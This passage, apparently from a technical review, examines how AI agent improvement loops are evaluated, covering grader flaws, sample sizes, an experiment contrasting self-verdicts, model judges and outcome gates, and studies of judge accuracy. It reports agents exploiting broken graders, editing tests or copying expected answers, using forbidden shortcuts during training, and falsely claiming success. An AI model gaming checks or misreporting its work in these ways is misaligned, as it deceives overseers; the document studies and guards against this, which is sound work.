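Some published methods report gains of 10 to 40 points, which are too large to be explained by luck. Zeng and colleagues traced many of these gains to flawed graders. SpreadsheetBench, for example, asks an agent to edit spreadsheets, but its grader read every formula as an empty cell, so an agent scored about 30 points higher if it wrote the calculated number instead of the formula. In a set of advanced maths questions, 85 had an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and that option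 was always the right answer.

The researchers gave the unimproved agents one additional sentence about the flaw, or about another rule that seemed responsible for the gain. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this sentence alone reproduced a median of 90% of the reported gain. After they repaired the flawed evaluations, the median gain of the same improved agents fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

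A noisy gate will accept a change that exploits such a flaw more readily than a modest real improvement, because the exploit raises the score on many tasks at once. A large real improvement can stand out in the same way. On a set of household tasks, two methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models by letting the agent remember more than its last two steps. GEPA also kept a gain of 5 to 8 points on a question-answering benchmark after the repair, because it had improved the agent's search for documents.

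Testing on held-out tasks does not expose a flaw that they share with the selection tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes harnesses that had learned fixed recipes for solving a benchmark's problems, based on how those problems were constructed. In extreme cases, the harnesses never called the language model. They also did well on the held-out problems, which were constructed the same way.

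### How many runs and attempts are enough

Zeng and colleagues use a standard formula to estimate how many runs a fair comparison of two methods needs:

N ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) / D)² × (τ² + σ²)

- N is the number of independent runs per method.
- D is the true difference to detect, in points.
- z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.
- σ is the standard deviation of the score when the same finished version takes the test repeatedly.
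- τ is the standard deviation of the true quality of versions produced by separate runs of the same method.

In nine papers on such methods, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the papers reported a variance estimate for any of its results. On Terminal-Bench, the combined standard deviation, √(τ² + σ²), is about 4.1 points, so detecting a 3.4-point difference takes 2 × (2.80/3.4)² × 4.1², or 23 runs per method. Detecting a 1.2-point difference takes 181 runs per method. With one run per method, the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench would score highest only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

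A gate compares two finished versions, so τ does not matter, but σ alone can be about 4 points on Terminal-Bench's 53 test tasks. By the same formula, reliably detecting a 3.4-point improvement would take about 22 full tests of each version, far too many to run in every cycle of most loops.

Zeng and colleagues suggest three ways to make small improvements easier to detect, though none is a better gate. The first is to measure specific behaviour, such as how often an agent's checking commands show their error messages instead of hiding them. The variance of this measure was 13 to 57 times lower than that of the pass-or-fail result. But an agent can improve its habits without solving more tasks, so they recommend the measure only for diagnosis. The second is to test how good the proposals are separately from how well the gate chooses among them, and the third is to publish σ and τ alongside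 every score.

Zeng and colleagues did test a gate that averages 16 attempts per validation task instead of relying on one. Over 16 runs of SkillOpt-Lite, the mean final test score was 64.4%, compared with 61.4% for the usual gate, and the best run reached 72.7%, compared with 64.8%. With single attempts, a lucky score of around 80% sometimes became the standard that later candidates had to beat, and progress stopped within four rounds. This is the lock-in that Hu and Tang suspected. Zeng and colleagues give no margin of error for the 3-point difference, and every validation required 16 times as many attempts.

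The evidence is therefore stronger for improving the measurement than for raising the threshold. A higher threshold leaves the score just as noisy, so it reduces false acceptances only by missing more real improvements. Using more attempts or more items can reduce both errors.

### Luck and favouritism in the same log

Luck and favouritism look the same in a log, because both produce a series of accepted changes and a score that rises while the real outcome does not improve. A team can tell them apart by repeating the measurement under different conditions, since luck changes from one test to the next but a self-favouring judge keeps making the same error.

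| Repeat measurement | If the score was lucky | If the judge favours the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, new items and new attempts | Most of the false gain disappears | The false gain remains |
| Different judge, same answers | The false gain remains | The false gain may disappear |

Replacing the judge will not fix a lucky score, because a new judge will correctly confirm that the agent answered those 16 questions well. A judge that shows favouritism will overrate the answers to any added questions too, so a longer test will not remove that bias. When a model scores its own work in a loop, both problems can occur at once, since its scores may be too generous and inconsistent.

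## An experiment that changed only what the evaluator could see

A fairer judge or a longer test cannot make up for information the judge never receives, such as how many visitors sign up on a signup page. To measure how much the signup count matters, Park and Choi gave one agent the same task under three gates, only one of which received the count.

The paper calls an evaluator "in-band" if all its information comes from the agent's conversation and files, as with a self-verdict or a text-reading judge. An "out-of-band" evaluator, such as an outcome gate, gets its own information from a source the agent cannot control. The paper uses "progress mirage" for a loop that reports progress while the real outcome stagnates or declines.

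### One agent, three gates

The agent's goal was to get as many signups as possible, and it could edit the landing page, the signup steps and the marketing text. Each gate had three separate runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in total. The agent's model, tools and task stayed the same throughout.

| Gate | What it received | When it accepted a change | What it told the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verdict | The agent's own report | The agent had edited a file and given a reason | The agent's own claim |
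| Text-reading judge | The agent's summary, the complete files, a list of the edits and the judge's earlier verdicts | A stronger model considered the change an improvement | The verdict and the reason for it |
| Outcome gate | The signup count | The count rose | The verdict, the change in the count and the current count |

Park and Choi tried to make the judge as good as a single model call allows. They instructed it to demand evidence and to reject by default. They also warned it that additions such as customer quotes or longer text can bloat a page and reduce signups, which hinted at what the simulator penalised.

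The simulator took the place of real visitors. It combined the page's four properties (a clear signup button, page size, number of steps and length of text) into a weighted sum s, then converted s into a visitor's chance of signing up:

P(signup) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

For example, a sum of −2 gives a 12% chance and a sum of −1 gives 27%. The simulator reused its random draws within a run, so the count never fell by chance.

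Every run began with a check that the agent could not reach the simulator's server or records. Park and Choi name three gaps in this check. The agent could place a link in a shared folder that leads the simulator to a different file, write instructions to the judge into the page's text, or, over a very long run, work out the simulator's weights from the exact counts. They observed no instructions to the judge, and nothing in the experiment encouraged the agent to attack its evaluator.

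### What happened to the signups

The average starting page had 33.3 signups. The table shows averages over three runs, except for the two acceptance rates, which combine all 18 cycles for each gate.

| Measure | Self-verdict | Text-reading judge | Outcome gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted per run | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Mirage rate | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Acceptance when the true change was zero or below | 100% | 40% | 0% |
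| Acceptance when the true change was positive | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Signups for the best accepted version | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Signups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed in all 54 cycles that its change would raise signups. In 30 of them (56%), the true effect was zero or negative. Because the claim never varied, it could not help a gate tell good changes from bad ones. The self-verdict gate accepted all 18 changes it received, so its mirage rate was the share of the agent's proposals that failed.

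The outcome gate's mirage rate is 0 by definition, so the informative results are the final signups and the error rates of the other two gates.

The agent's proposals failed in 10 of 18 cycles under each gate, which Park and Choi call a coincidence, but the gates differed in which changes stayed on the page. On average, the outcome-gate runs finished 36 signups ahead of the self-verdict runs. The self-verdict runs were already about 18 signups behind at their best version, and they lost an average of 18 more after reaching it. Their best version may have been worse because harmful changes that stay on the page can hold back later versions too, but with three runs per gate it could also be luck. The outcome-gate runs ended at 130, 117 and 92 signups, and one self-verdict run ended at 91.

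The first table shows that self-verdict run cycle by cycle. Signups peaked at 104 after three changes and fell with each of the next three. An outcome gate judging the same six changes would have kept only the first three, and signups would have stayed at 104. The agent would also have learned that its text about other customers had failed, and might then have tried something other than an email field and a testimonial. Signups in the other two self-verdict runs also peaked and then declined.

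All nine runs began with a real improvement, because the starting page lacked a clear signup button and had too many steps. The gates produced different results only after the obvious improvements had run out, so a one-cycle test would have missed the problem.

The harness also has to act on the verdict. In an early version of the experiment, rejected changes stayed on the page, and final signups did not clearly differ between gates.

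### What the judge could not learn from the files

The judge was more selective than the self-verdict. It accepted 4 of the 10 changes that did not help and 5 of the 8 that did. In one cycle, the agent added a styled opening section and a list of benefits. The judge accepted this as a clean change that made signing up easier, but signups fell by 23. In another cycle, the judge accepted a short passage about other customers directly above the signup button, despite the warning in its instructions, and signups fell by 10.

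Park and Choi argue that the judge lacked information, not critical ability. It could work out the page's size and the length of its text from the complete files, but not how strongly either one affected signups. For that, it had to rely on general advice about web design, some of which did not hold in the simulation.

The judge's rejections of good changes are harder to count as mistakes. It rejected three changes that raised signups by 7, 15 and 16. The first removed a verification step, and the judge's stated reason for rejecting it was that it would only produce more unverified signups. Park and Choi acknowledge that this reason was sound, and that their simulator counts a worthless signup the same as a genuine one. If that change is counted as bad, the judge accepted 4 of 11 bad changes and 5 of 7 good ones.

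In the other two cases, the judge flagged a rewrite for possibly breaking links on the page. Its evidence was circumstantial, so it may have been wrong. But the simulator's four properties don't include working links, so a broken link might not have lowered the count. On a real site, all three rejections could have been correct.

### A task with the answer in the files

If the judge failed because it could not see the outcome, it should do well when the outcome is visible in the files. Park and Choi tested this with a second task, in which the page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text. Every gate received this list, and the true score was the number of requirements the page met. Each gate again had three runs of six cycles.

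| Gate | Mirage rate when the outcome was signups | Mirage rate when the outcome was the visible list |
|---|---|---|
| Self-verdict | 56% | 50% |
| Text-reading judge | 44% | 0% |
| Outcome gate | 0% (by definition) | 0% (by definition) |

The judge accepted every change that brought the page closer to the list and rejected all others. After the page met all five requirements, the agent kept proposing small edits, such as new wording or example text in a form field. The judge rejected these as unproductive, while the self-verdict accepted them. Making the list visible did not help the self-verdict because it never checked the page against the list.

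In an earlier version of the experiment, the judge had a mirage rate of 17% on this task. It received shortened files and no list of edits, so it could mistake a good page for a good change. The errors disappeared once it received the complete files, the edits and its own past verdicts.

This control task makes it less likely that the judge was simply careless or badly instructed. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of visibility, because checking for a form and counting words is easier than predicting what visitors will do. The bad changes also differed, since those on the control task left the score unchanged, while those the judge accepted on the signup task made the page worse. A more direct test would keep the signup task and give the same judge the signup count in half of the runs.

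Park and Choi also cite a 2025 experiment by Gabor and colleagues, who found that a text-reading judge was very good at detecting coding agents that cheated on tests, and that hidden tests added little. In those tasks, the text the judge could read contained the evidence of cheating.

### When the agent learns only the verdict

With the outcome gate, the agent also saw exactly how far signups had risen or fallen. It could use those numbers to plan its next change, so the better results might have come from better feedback rather than a better gate. To separate the two, Park and Choi added three runs in which the gate still used the signup count but the agent saw only whether the gate had accepted its change.

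These runs ended at 122, 104 and 104 signups, an average of 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent received the numbers. Half of the agent's proposals failed, compared with 56% before. So the exact numbers don't seem to explain the outcome gate's advantage over the other gates.

They might still help somewhat. With three runs of each kind and results that varied this much, the data are compatible with a true difference of 20 signups in either direction. The bare verdict also gives the agent outside information, because "accepted" means that signups rose.

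### Objections and the authors' replies

The judge's error rates come from only 18 cycles, too few to show whether it did better than chance. If it had picked nine of the 18 changes at random, it would have picked at least five of the eight improvements about 32% of the time. If the cycles were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate at which it accepted changes that did not help would run from about 17% to 69%. Park and Choi call the study a pilot and claim only that a gap exists and its direction, not its size.

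Their criterion for whether a strong judge could close the gap was also very strict. The judge's mirage rate had to be within 5 percentage points of the outcome gate's, which is always zero. With nine acceptances, a single mistake would have made the rate 11%. The judge made four mistakes, but a moderately good judge would have failed too.

The study also tested only one judge model with one set of instructions on the final version of each task, so it did not measure how much a better judge would help. Comparing the judge with the self-verdict does not show this either, because the self-verdict came from the agent that had done the work, which used a different model and had no instructions to be critical.

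The self-verdict involved very little judgment. It accepted any cycle in which the agent edited a file and gave a reason, and the experiment did not ask the agent to grade its work critically. Park and Choi reply that this is what they wanted to measure, since a loop that trusts an agent's claims will accept everything if the agent always claims success. They are right about such a loop, but the 56% figure is little evidence of how well an agent could assess its work if asked to look for problems. Kaddour and colleagues found that reviewers became less confident when told to look for bugs. A fourth gate, using the agent's own model with the judge's strict instructions, would have shown how much of the difference between the two in-band gates came from the instructions.

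A more basic problem is that the simulator's designers chose the weights that determine how often plausible edits fail. In the self-verdict runs, 10 of 18 edits reduced signups, while only about a third of the ideas in Microsoft's experiments made their target metric worse. If the designers had chosen weights that favoured text about other customers, the passage that reduced signups by 10 could have been an improvement, and the judge's mirage rate would have been 3 of 9 instead of 4 of 9.

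Park and Choi reply that the gap comes from the count's independence of anything the agent says, not from any particular weights, and that many plausible ideas fail in experiments on real websites. The second reply is more convincing. The agent can't raise the count by what it says, but a judge could still predict the count well if the usual design advice worked in the simulation. The gap depends on plausible changes often failing, which does happen on real sites, though perhaps less often than in the simulation.

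They accept that the size of the gap depends on the weights, and they plan to vary the weights in a larger study. The ranking of the gates by mirage rate was the same in three versions of the experiment, but the changes they describe between versions affected how rejected edits were undone and how signup buttons were detected, not the weights.

The main result also depends on the widened definition of a mirage. Under the original wording, all three mirage rates on the signup task would be zero, because every accepted change that failed to help reduced signups. The new definition makes more sense, and the final signup counts do not depend on it.

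The registration offers limited protection against choices made after the results are known. The researchers recorded their hypotheses and thresholds before taking measurements but never froze the document. They also changed the apparatus partway through, which they disclosed. For these reasons, they describe the results as exploratory.

The outcome gate received an exact count immediately after each change, whereas a real website produces noisy counts over days or weeks. Park and Choi acknowledge that a gate which accepts only positive changes could reject real improvements under those conditions. The final signups of 113.0 therefore show what a gate can achieve with perfect measurement of the chosen outcome.

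### The web service that prompted the study

The six-week field case prompted the experiment. In that case, a loop that rewarded new analysis accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while the web service's real results stayed flat or at zero. The loop continued even after the agent recognised the stagnation, because an analysis of the stagnation could also count as new analysis.

The operators then changed the rule to require real-world results and had a separate program enforce it. In the cycles that followed, the agent switched from producing analysis to releasing changes.

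This sequence suggests that the new rule changed the agent's behaviour, but one case cannot show which part of the intervention mattered, because the definition of success and the evaluator changed at the same time. The new program could also accept evidence such as a code change or a live web page even when the outside measures had not moved, so the agent may simply have produced what the new rule rewarded. Park and Choi describe a change in the agent's behaviour but do not report a rise in signups.

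The case also cannot show that the old loop caused the flat results, because no comparable service ran with a different gate over the same weeks. There may have been little demand for the service, or six weeks may have been too short for search engines to send many visitors. Park and Choi have kept the service anonymous, so outsiders cannot examine its records.

The experiment only partly fills this gap. The researchers planned but did not run a comparison between rewarding analysis and rewarding outcomes, although this difference is the most obvious explanation for the field case. They also postponed a test of whether an outcome gate's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

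### Whether access matters more than ability

Nobody appears to have published a replication or follow-up. Park and Choi plan a larger study with several models and a second kind of outcome measure, taken from server logs. Until that study is done, other tasks provide the best evidence for their broader claim that what a judge can see matters more than how good the judge is.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) to decide whether each of 1,100 claims was supported by a document. Each model judged the claims once with the document and once without it. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of correct claims it leaves alone, so guessing gives 50%.

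The three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The document raised scores by about 20 points, while the choice of judge changed them by about 2, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini. Kumar and colleagues note that three judges are a narrow range. A model with more knowledge of the subject might recognise more false claims without the document.

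One of their examples shows why a judge needs evidence as well as ability. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant with three retrieved passages answered that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that read only this careful answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also received the passages, it noticed that one gave a price range per square foot.

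Access did not always help much, however. The source material raised balanced accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.9% for dialogues and from 68.9% to 70.0% for summaries of long documents. Extra material could even lower the score. A judge of news summaries scored 76.9% with the original article, but 61.8% when it also received a correct summary written by a person. It then flagged many accurate sentences, perhaps because the human-written summary did not mention the same facts.

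Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a model revises its work in response to a judge. They used 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as length or format.

| Feedback before one revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| From a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
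| An exact list of the unmet requirements | 90% |

The responses met 84% of the requirements before the revision, so feedback from the judge without the instructions made them worse. When 300 of the responses went through three rounds of revision, the share fell each time, from 85% to 73%, 71% and 68%. This judge couldn't see any of the task, which would be unusual in practice. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the specific requirements, and its feedback still lowered the share by 8 points after one round.

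The quality of the judge mattered more once it could see the problem. When both judges could see the school maths problems, feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the share of correct solutions by 5.7 percentage points. Feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it by 2 percentage points, though that loss could be due to chance.

These experiments gave judges more text, whereas an outcome gate relies on the state of the outside world. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared these two sources of evidence by having the same judge model either read an agent's transcript or inspect the environment the agent had changed. Inspection revealed more harm in two settings and slightly less in a third.

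The signup judge's errors seem more likely to have come from missing information than from the agent's optimistic summary persuading it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports a randomised test of whether such summaries sway judges, using 21 agent configurations and 100 software issues. Judges saw a patch alone, the patch with the agent's own final message, or the patch with a message from a different issue. The agent's own message did not raise the average rate at which judges accepted wrong patches, and the results are consistent with an increase of at most about 1 to 3.5 points. Advani likewise found that hiding the final message helped most judges only slightly, if at all. This evidence is indirect, since the signup judge was assessing web pages, not patches.

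A judge can also fail to use evidence that it has. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined customer-service runs from tau2-bench, including 11 in which the agent made a change that company policy prohibited, such as cancelling a booking. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, could see these changes in the record of the agent's actions. It still passed 10 of the 11 runs when it had the full transcript, and all 11 when it also had the policy.

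A stronger model passed 6 of the 11. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the runs in which the agent had acted correctly. Im found that a simple rule caught all 11 without calling a model. The rule compared whether the task required a database change with whether one had occurred. Someone must specify in advance whether each task should change the database, and the rule does not check whether a permitted change has the right content.

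## Giving the verdict to a separate model

Many loops have no outside measurement fast enough to use in every cycle, so developers often have a second model judge the work. The judge may be the same model in a new conversation or a different model that can operate the finished program, and these two arrangements correct different errors.

### What separation changes

A separate judge can differ from the working agent in five ways:

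| What changes | Error it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the judge starts a new conversation | Leniency towards work in the model's own earlier turn (self-attribution bias) | Missing facts, and mistakes in any notes it receives |
| Authorship: a model other than the author judges | A preference for its own text | A shared taste for model-written text |
| Instructions: the judge must look for faults | Approval by default | More rejections of good work, if the judge only becomes stricter |
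| Model: a more capable model judges | Faults that the weaker model cannot recognise | Errors that both models make |
| Tools: the judge can run the program or query a database | False reports, and faults that appear only in use | Results that depend on people or on later events |

An agent may misread an online shop's discount rule and write tests that repeat the mistake. A separate model that starts fresh with the original request and the code may notice the mistake because it hasn't already interpreted the rule. Starting fresh doesn't help if the model receives only the agent's note that the discount is done and all tests pass. With either input, the model can't determine whether the discount will increase sales.

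The goal checker in Claude Code, for example, can reach a different conclusion from the working agent, but it has no tools, so it cannot gather its own evidence.

### Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator

Anthropic's 2026 account of its long coding runs describes a harness that changes the context, instructions and tools, but uses the same model to build and to judge. The first version used Claude Opus 4.5 and divided the work among three agents:

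1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would carry over into everything built later.
2. The builder proposes the next feature and a way to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on what "done" means. Only then does the builder write code.
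3. The builder completes the feature and reviews its own work.
4. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the server and the database.
5. The evaluator grades the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the builder receives a list of faults and has to fix them.

The agents communicate through files. Agreeing on the criteria before the work starts makes it harder to lower the standard if the work turns out badly. The criteria can be detailed. One stage, which included a level editor, had 27 of them. But the builder helps write the criteria, so they can still contain a misunderstanding that both agents share.

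An Anthropic engineer gave the full harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a game the engineer could play, although a character sank into a platform and a wall blocked the way. The harness run cost over 20 times as much as the single-agent run.

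The evaluator performed poorly at first. It found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds of this, the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that were harder to reach.

According to Anthropic, making a separate evaluator sceptical is far easier than making a builder critical of its own work. The evaluator's early approvals show that separation was not enough. The later improvement came from rewriting the instructions to match one engineer's judgment, which may not carry over to other projects. Anthropic's guide to evaluation says model graders need to be calibrated against people. It gives the example of Descript, a video-editing company that replaced manual grading with model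 graders but still periodically checks them against people.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed parts of the harness one at a time. The new model could work without dividing the task into stages, so the evaluator reviewed the application only at the end. The evaluator became an unnecessary expense for tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably, but it still helped with harder ones. The harness built a music production program in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users could not drag audio clips along the timeline, and later that the recording button did not record anything. It was less useful for judging the music, because Claude cannot hear.

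In a separate set of design experiments, the evaluator's scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. In those cases, a harness that keeps only the latest version would lose the design the engineer preferred.

This engineering account describes selected runs and has no controlled sample. The video game comparison changed the specification, division of work, design guidance and amount of computation as well as the evaluator, so it cannot show how much the evaluator contributed. A fairer test would run the full harness on many requests with and without the evaluator, and would also give repeated single-agent attempts the same budget.

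### How often judges agree with people

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, tested judges on a much larger sample. They collected 1,302 runs in which agents used websites, for example to shop or manage office tasks, and had experts label each run as a success or failure. They then compared 12 model judges with the experts on two measures:

precision = successful runs that the judge accepted / all runs that it accepted

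recall = successful runs that the judge accepted / all successful runs

A precision of 70% means 30% of the accepted runs had failed. This is similar to a mirage rate, which is the share of accepted cycles that did not help.

The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The benchmarks' own handwritten rules reached 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall, so a gate that used them would have rejected almost half of the successful work. One rule rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent had replied with a full sentence instead of just the park's name.

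Such errors can also reverse the ranking of agents. On one benchmark, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, and the handwritten rules gave them 25.6% and 29.5%, so both methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher.

Judges often accepted the agent's account. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent stopped after putting the cereal in the cart, but the judge concluded that the agent had bought it.

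Newer judges are stricter, at least on part of this collection. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports precision of 77 to 89% for general-purpose models on 292 of the runs, but recall of only 35 to 65%. These judges received only a shortened text version of the final page, without screenshots, which may explain some of the successes they missed.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study of 931 runs on Android phones. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with simple instructions and 48 screenshots, agreed with the human label 90.9% of the time. More elaborate methods were not consistently better. Switching models while keeping the same method changed accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 points. In the hardest cases for two of the judge models, one model mostly rejected good runs and the other mostly accepted bad ones.

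Pairs of human annotators in the phone study gave the same label 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. A judge can therefore come close to human agreement and still be wrong about roughly one run in ten.

Explicit criteria may help. *iPrefBench* (2026) had a judge and people grade 100 phone runs against a list of requirements, and reports 97% agreement between them. But *iOSWorld* (2026), which also used such a list, reports 89% agreement on 128 runs, and larger judges did no better.

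Agreement with people is also a weaker standard than agreement with the outcome, because a person reading the same record as the judge may lack the same fact. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a customer who asked an agent to change all pending T-shirt orders. The agent made 12 of the 13 necessary tool calls correctly and reported that everything was done, but one order remained unchanged. A human panel rated the customer's satisfaction 5.5 out of 7, and two automatic ratings were 7. In an airline case that also ended in failure, one automatic rating was 7, but a judge from another company gave 1.

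### Do judges lack information or fail to use it?

Three studies appear to disagree about what limits a judge. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that judges were very good at spotting improper solutions to programming problems. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and left most of the tests in a file that the agents could read and edit. An agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or changing the tests. A judge then read the problem and the final program and decided whether the agent had cheated, used a shortcut that worked only for some inputs, or made a legitimate attempt.

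On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 caught every known case of cheating and raised one false alarm. Hidden tests were less reliable at detecting cheating. Of 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three shortcut solutions passed all the visible and hidden tests.

However, the 308 submissions included just 12 cases of cheating, and only about four of those were on problems with clear requirements. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only the submissions that at least one automatic method had flagged, so cheating that every method missed would not count as an error.

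The judge also had an easier task than a gate usually does, because it only had to detect cheating and not decide whether a program was correct. Depending on the agent, 21 to 37% of the programs for clear problems were legitimate but incorrect. A gate that checked only for cheating would accept all of them, although nearly all would have failed the visible tests.

Advani's judges did little better than guessing when deciding whether an agent had done what a customer asked. Three of them also received the benchmark's task specification, including a list of the expected actions. Advani concludes that "judges do not lack information, they fail to use it". By contrast, Park and Choi conclude that the judge in their signup experiment lacked the fact it needed to decide.

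Where the evidence was, and how hard it was to find, explains much of the difference:

| Test | What the judge had to decide | Where the evidence was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | Did the agent cheat? | In one program | Few errors |
| Park and Choi, visible requirements | Did the page meet more of them? | In the files and a short list | No errors |
| Advani | Did the agent do what the customer asked? | Spread across a long record | Little better than guessing |
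| Park and Choi, signups | Did more visitors sign up? | Outside the text | Errors in both directions |

A judge needs access to the relevant evidence, but it also has to find that evidence and compare it with the request. This was easy when a program contained copied answers. It can be harder in a customer-service run, where the failure might be one missing change among a dozen correct ones.

The age of the models is unlikely to be the main reason for the different results. GPT-4o was used in both studies, and it missed one case of cheating and raised no false alarms on the clear programming problems but was close to guessing on Advani's customer-service runs. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger programs and cite another study that found this. In the BOBA-Bench experiment, much newer models did little better than guessing, even though they could run tests.

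Advani's conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Advani compares Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC with the specification (0.632) to its best AUROC without it (0.640). But the higher score came from a setup that also removed the agent's final message, so two things changed at once. When only the specification was added, Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, while Llama 3.3's hardly changed. The specification may have helped Sonnet and GPT-4o a little, but with about 200 runs these differences could be due to chance. The two reasoning models in the study never received the specification.

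Neither Advani's study nor Park and Choi's settles which explanation is right. To test this, researchers could have weak and strong judges assess the same runs, first with the transcript alone, then with the specification, and finally with the result of a database query. If the specification helps only the strong judges, the weak ones are failing to use it. If even the strong judges improve only with the query result, the transcript doesn't contain the information they need.

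### Tests, web agents, users and automated reviewers

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares four ways of checking coding agents, drawing on the training of Alibaba's Qwen models. The team wants a check to be scalable, faithful to what the user wants, and robust, meaning that it still works when an agent learns to maximise its score. They argue that most existing methods meet only two of these three criteria.

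| Check | Task | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Repairing existing software | Cheap and repeatable | Agents can pass by looking up the original fix |
| Agent that operates a web page | Web design | Finds faults that appear only in use | Misses qualities such as how smooth an animation feels |
| User feedback | Everyday programming help | Comes from the person who wanted the work | Users rarely confirm that something worked |
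| Agent that reviews a whole project | Building a program from a specification | Covers features that have no ready-made tests | Can overlook, excuse or repair faults |

The team tested each method on a different kind of task, so the results do not rank them.

When only tests checked its work during training, a Qwen model passed them while using a forbidden shortcut in 28.6% of runs. After a monitor was added to read the record of each training run and penalise shortcuts, that rate fell to 0.6%, and the share of runs that passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the monitor also supplied these counts, so a passing run with a shortcut it missed would count as a clean success.

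For web pages, judges that read code and looked at still images led the model to write longer and longer code. The team replaced them with a judge that planned clicks and other actions, had a program carry them out in a browser, and examined the recording. Code length then stayed stable. Training on pages that this judge selected raised the score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. This supports Anthropic's decision to let its evaluator use the application.

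A model labelled user feedback in 535,737 rounds of conversation between software engineers and a coding assistant. After the initial request, 76.6% of user messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Users usually moved on to the next request when something worked. They may also move on when they haven't noticed a fault, so the absence of a complaint is weak evidence of success.

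The automated reviewer had to judge whole programs, and its early mistakes resembled those of Anthropic's evaluator. It often read the code without running it, or tested individual functions without checking that the whole program started. Sometimes it fixed the builder's code before grading it, or argued that a failing test did not matter.

The team tested the reviewer by having it pick the best of up to four versions of a program and checking its choice against the original project's tests. Better instructions raised its accuracy from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding more rules lowered it to 59.6%. Even with the best instructions, the version it picked scored on average about 9 points out of 100 below the best one. That gap was no smaller than with the earlier instructions because, although the reviewer found the best version more often, its wrong picks scored further below it.

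The choice of reviewer model mattered too. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best version 70.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. The programs that the four tested reviewers considered good enough averaged only 60 to 62 points out of 100 on the original tests. Those tests are an imperfect measure, but a completion check that relied on any of these reviewers would probably accept a lot of unfinished work.

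### Updating the judge as the agent improves

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed check can remain effective as an agent improves, because a more capable agent can find shortcuts that nobody anticipated. Even after the team had closed the known loopholes, agents retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of runs. Those runs passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so training on test results alone would reward the behaviour. The team therefore reviewed new runs at regular intervals during training and added any new shortcuts to the monitor.

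The second reason is that a judge set up to grade weak work may give all strong work similar scores. The scores then no longer show which of two good versions is better, even if neither uses a shortcut.

The training results support the first reason more directly than the second, and they come from one company's models. The claim that every fixed check eventually fails is also too broad. A program that counts words does not need to be replaced when the writer improves, although the word count may become a worse guide to what users want.

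Anthropic's experience seems to suggest the opposite, since its evaluator became less necessary when the model improved. But a better model can make fewer ordinary mistakes while the remaining ones are harder to find. A team that changes its agent's model should therefore retest the judge on recent work with known outcomes, and measure how often it accepts bad work and rejects good work. If the team also changes the judge, it needs to rescore earlier versions of the agent with the new one.

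## Accepting changes only on outside results

Even a good judge of finished work cannot know what users will do with it. An outcome gate measures what they do. In Park and Choi's signup experiment, the runs with such a gate ended with the most signups, but the gate's signup count was exact and immediate. On a real service, results arrive late, and the loop has to keep running in the meantime.

### How an outcome gate works

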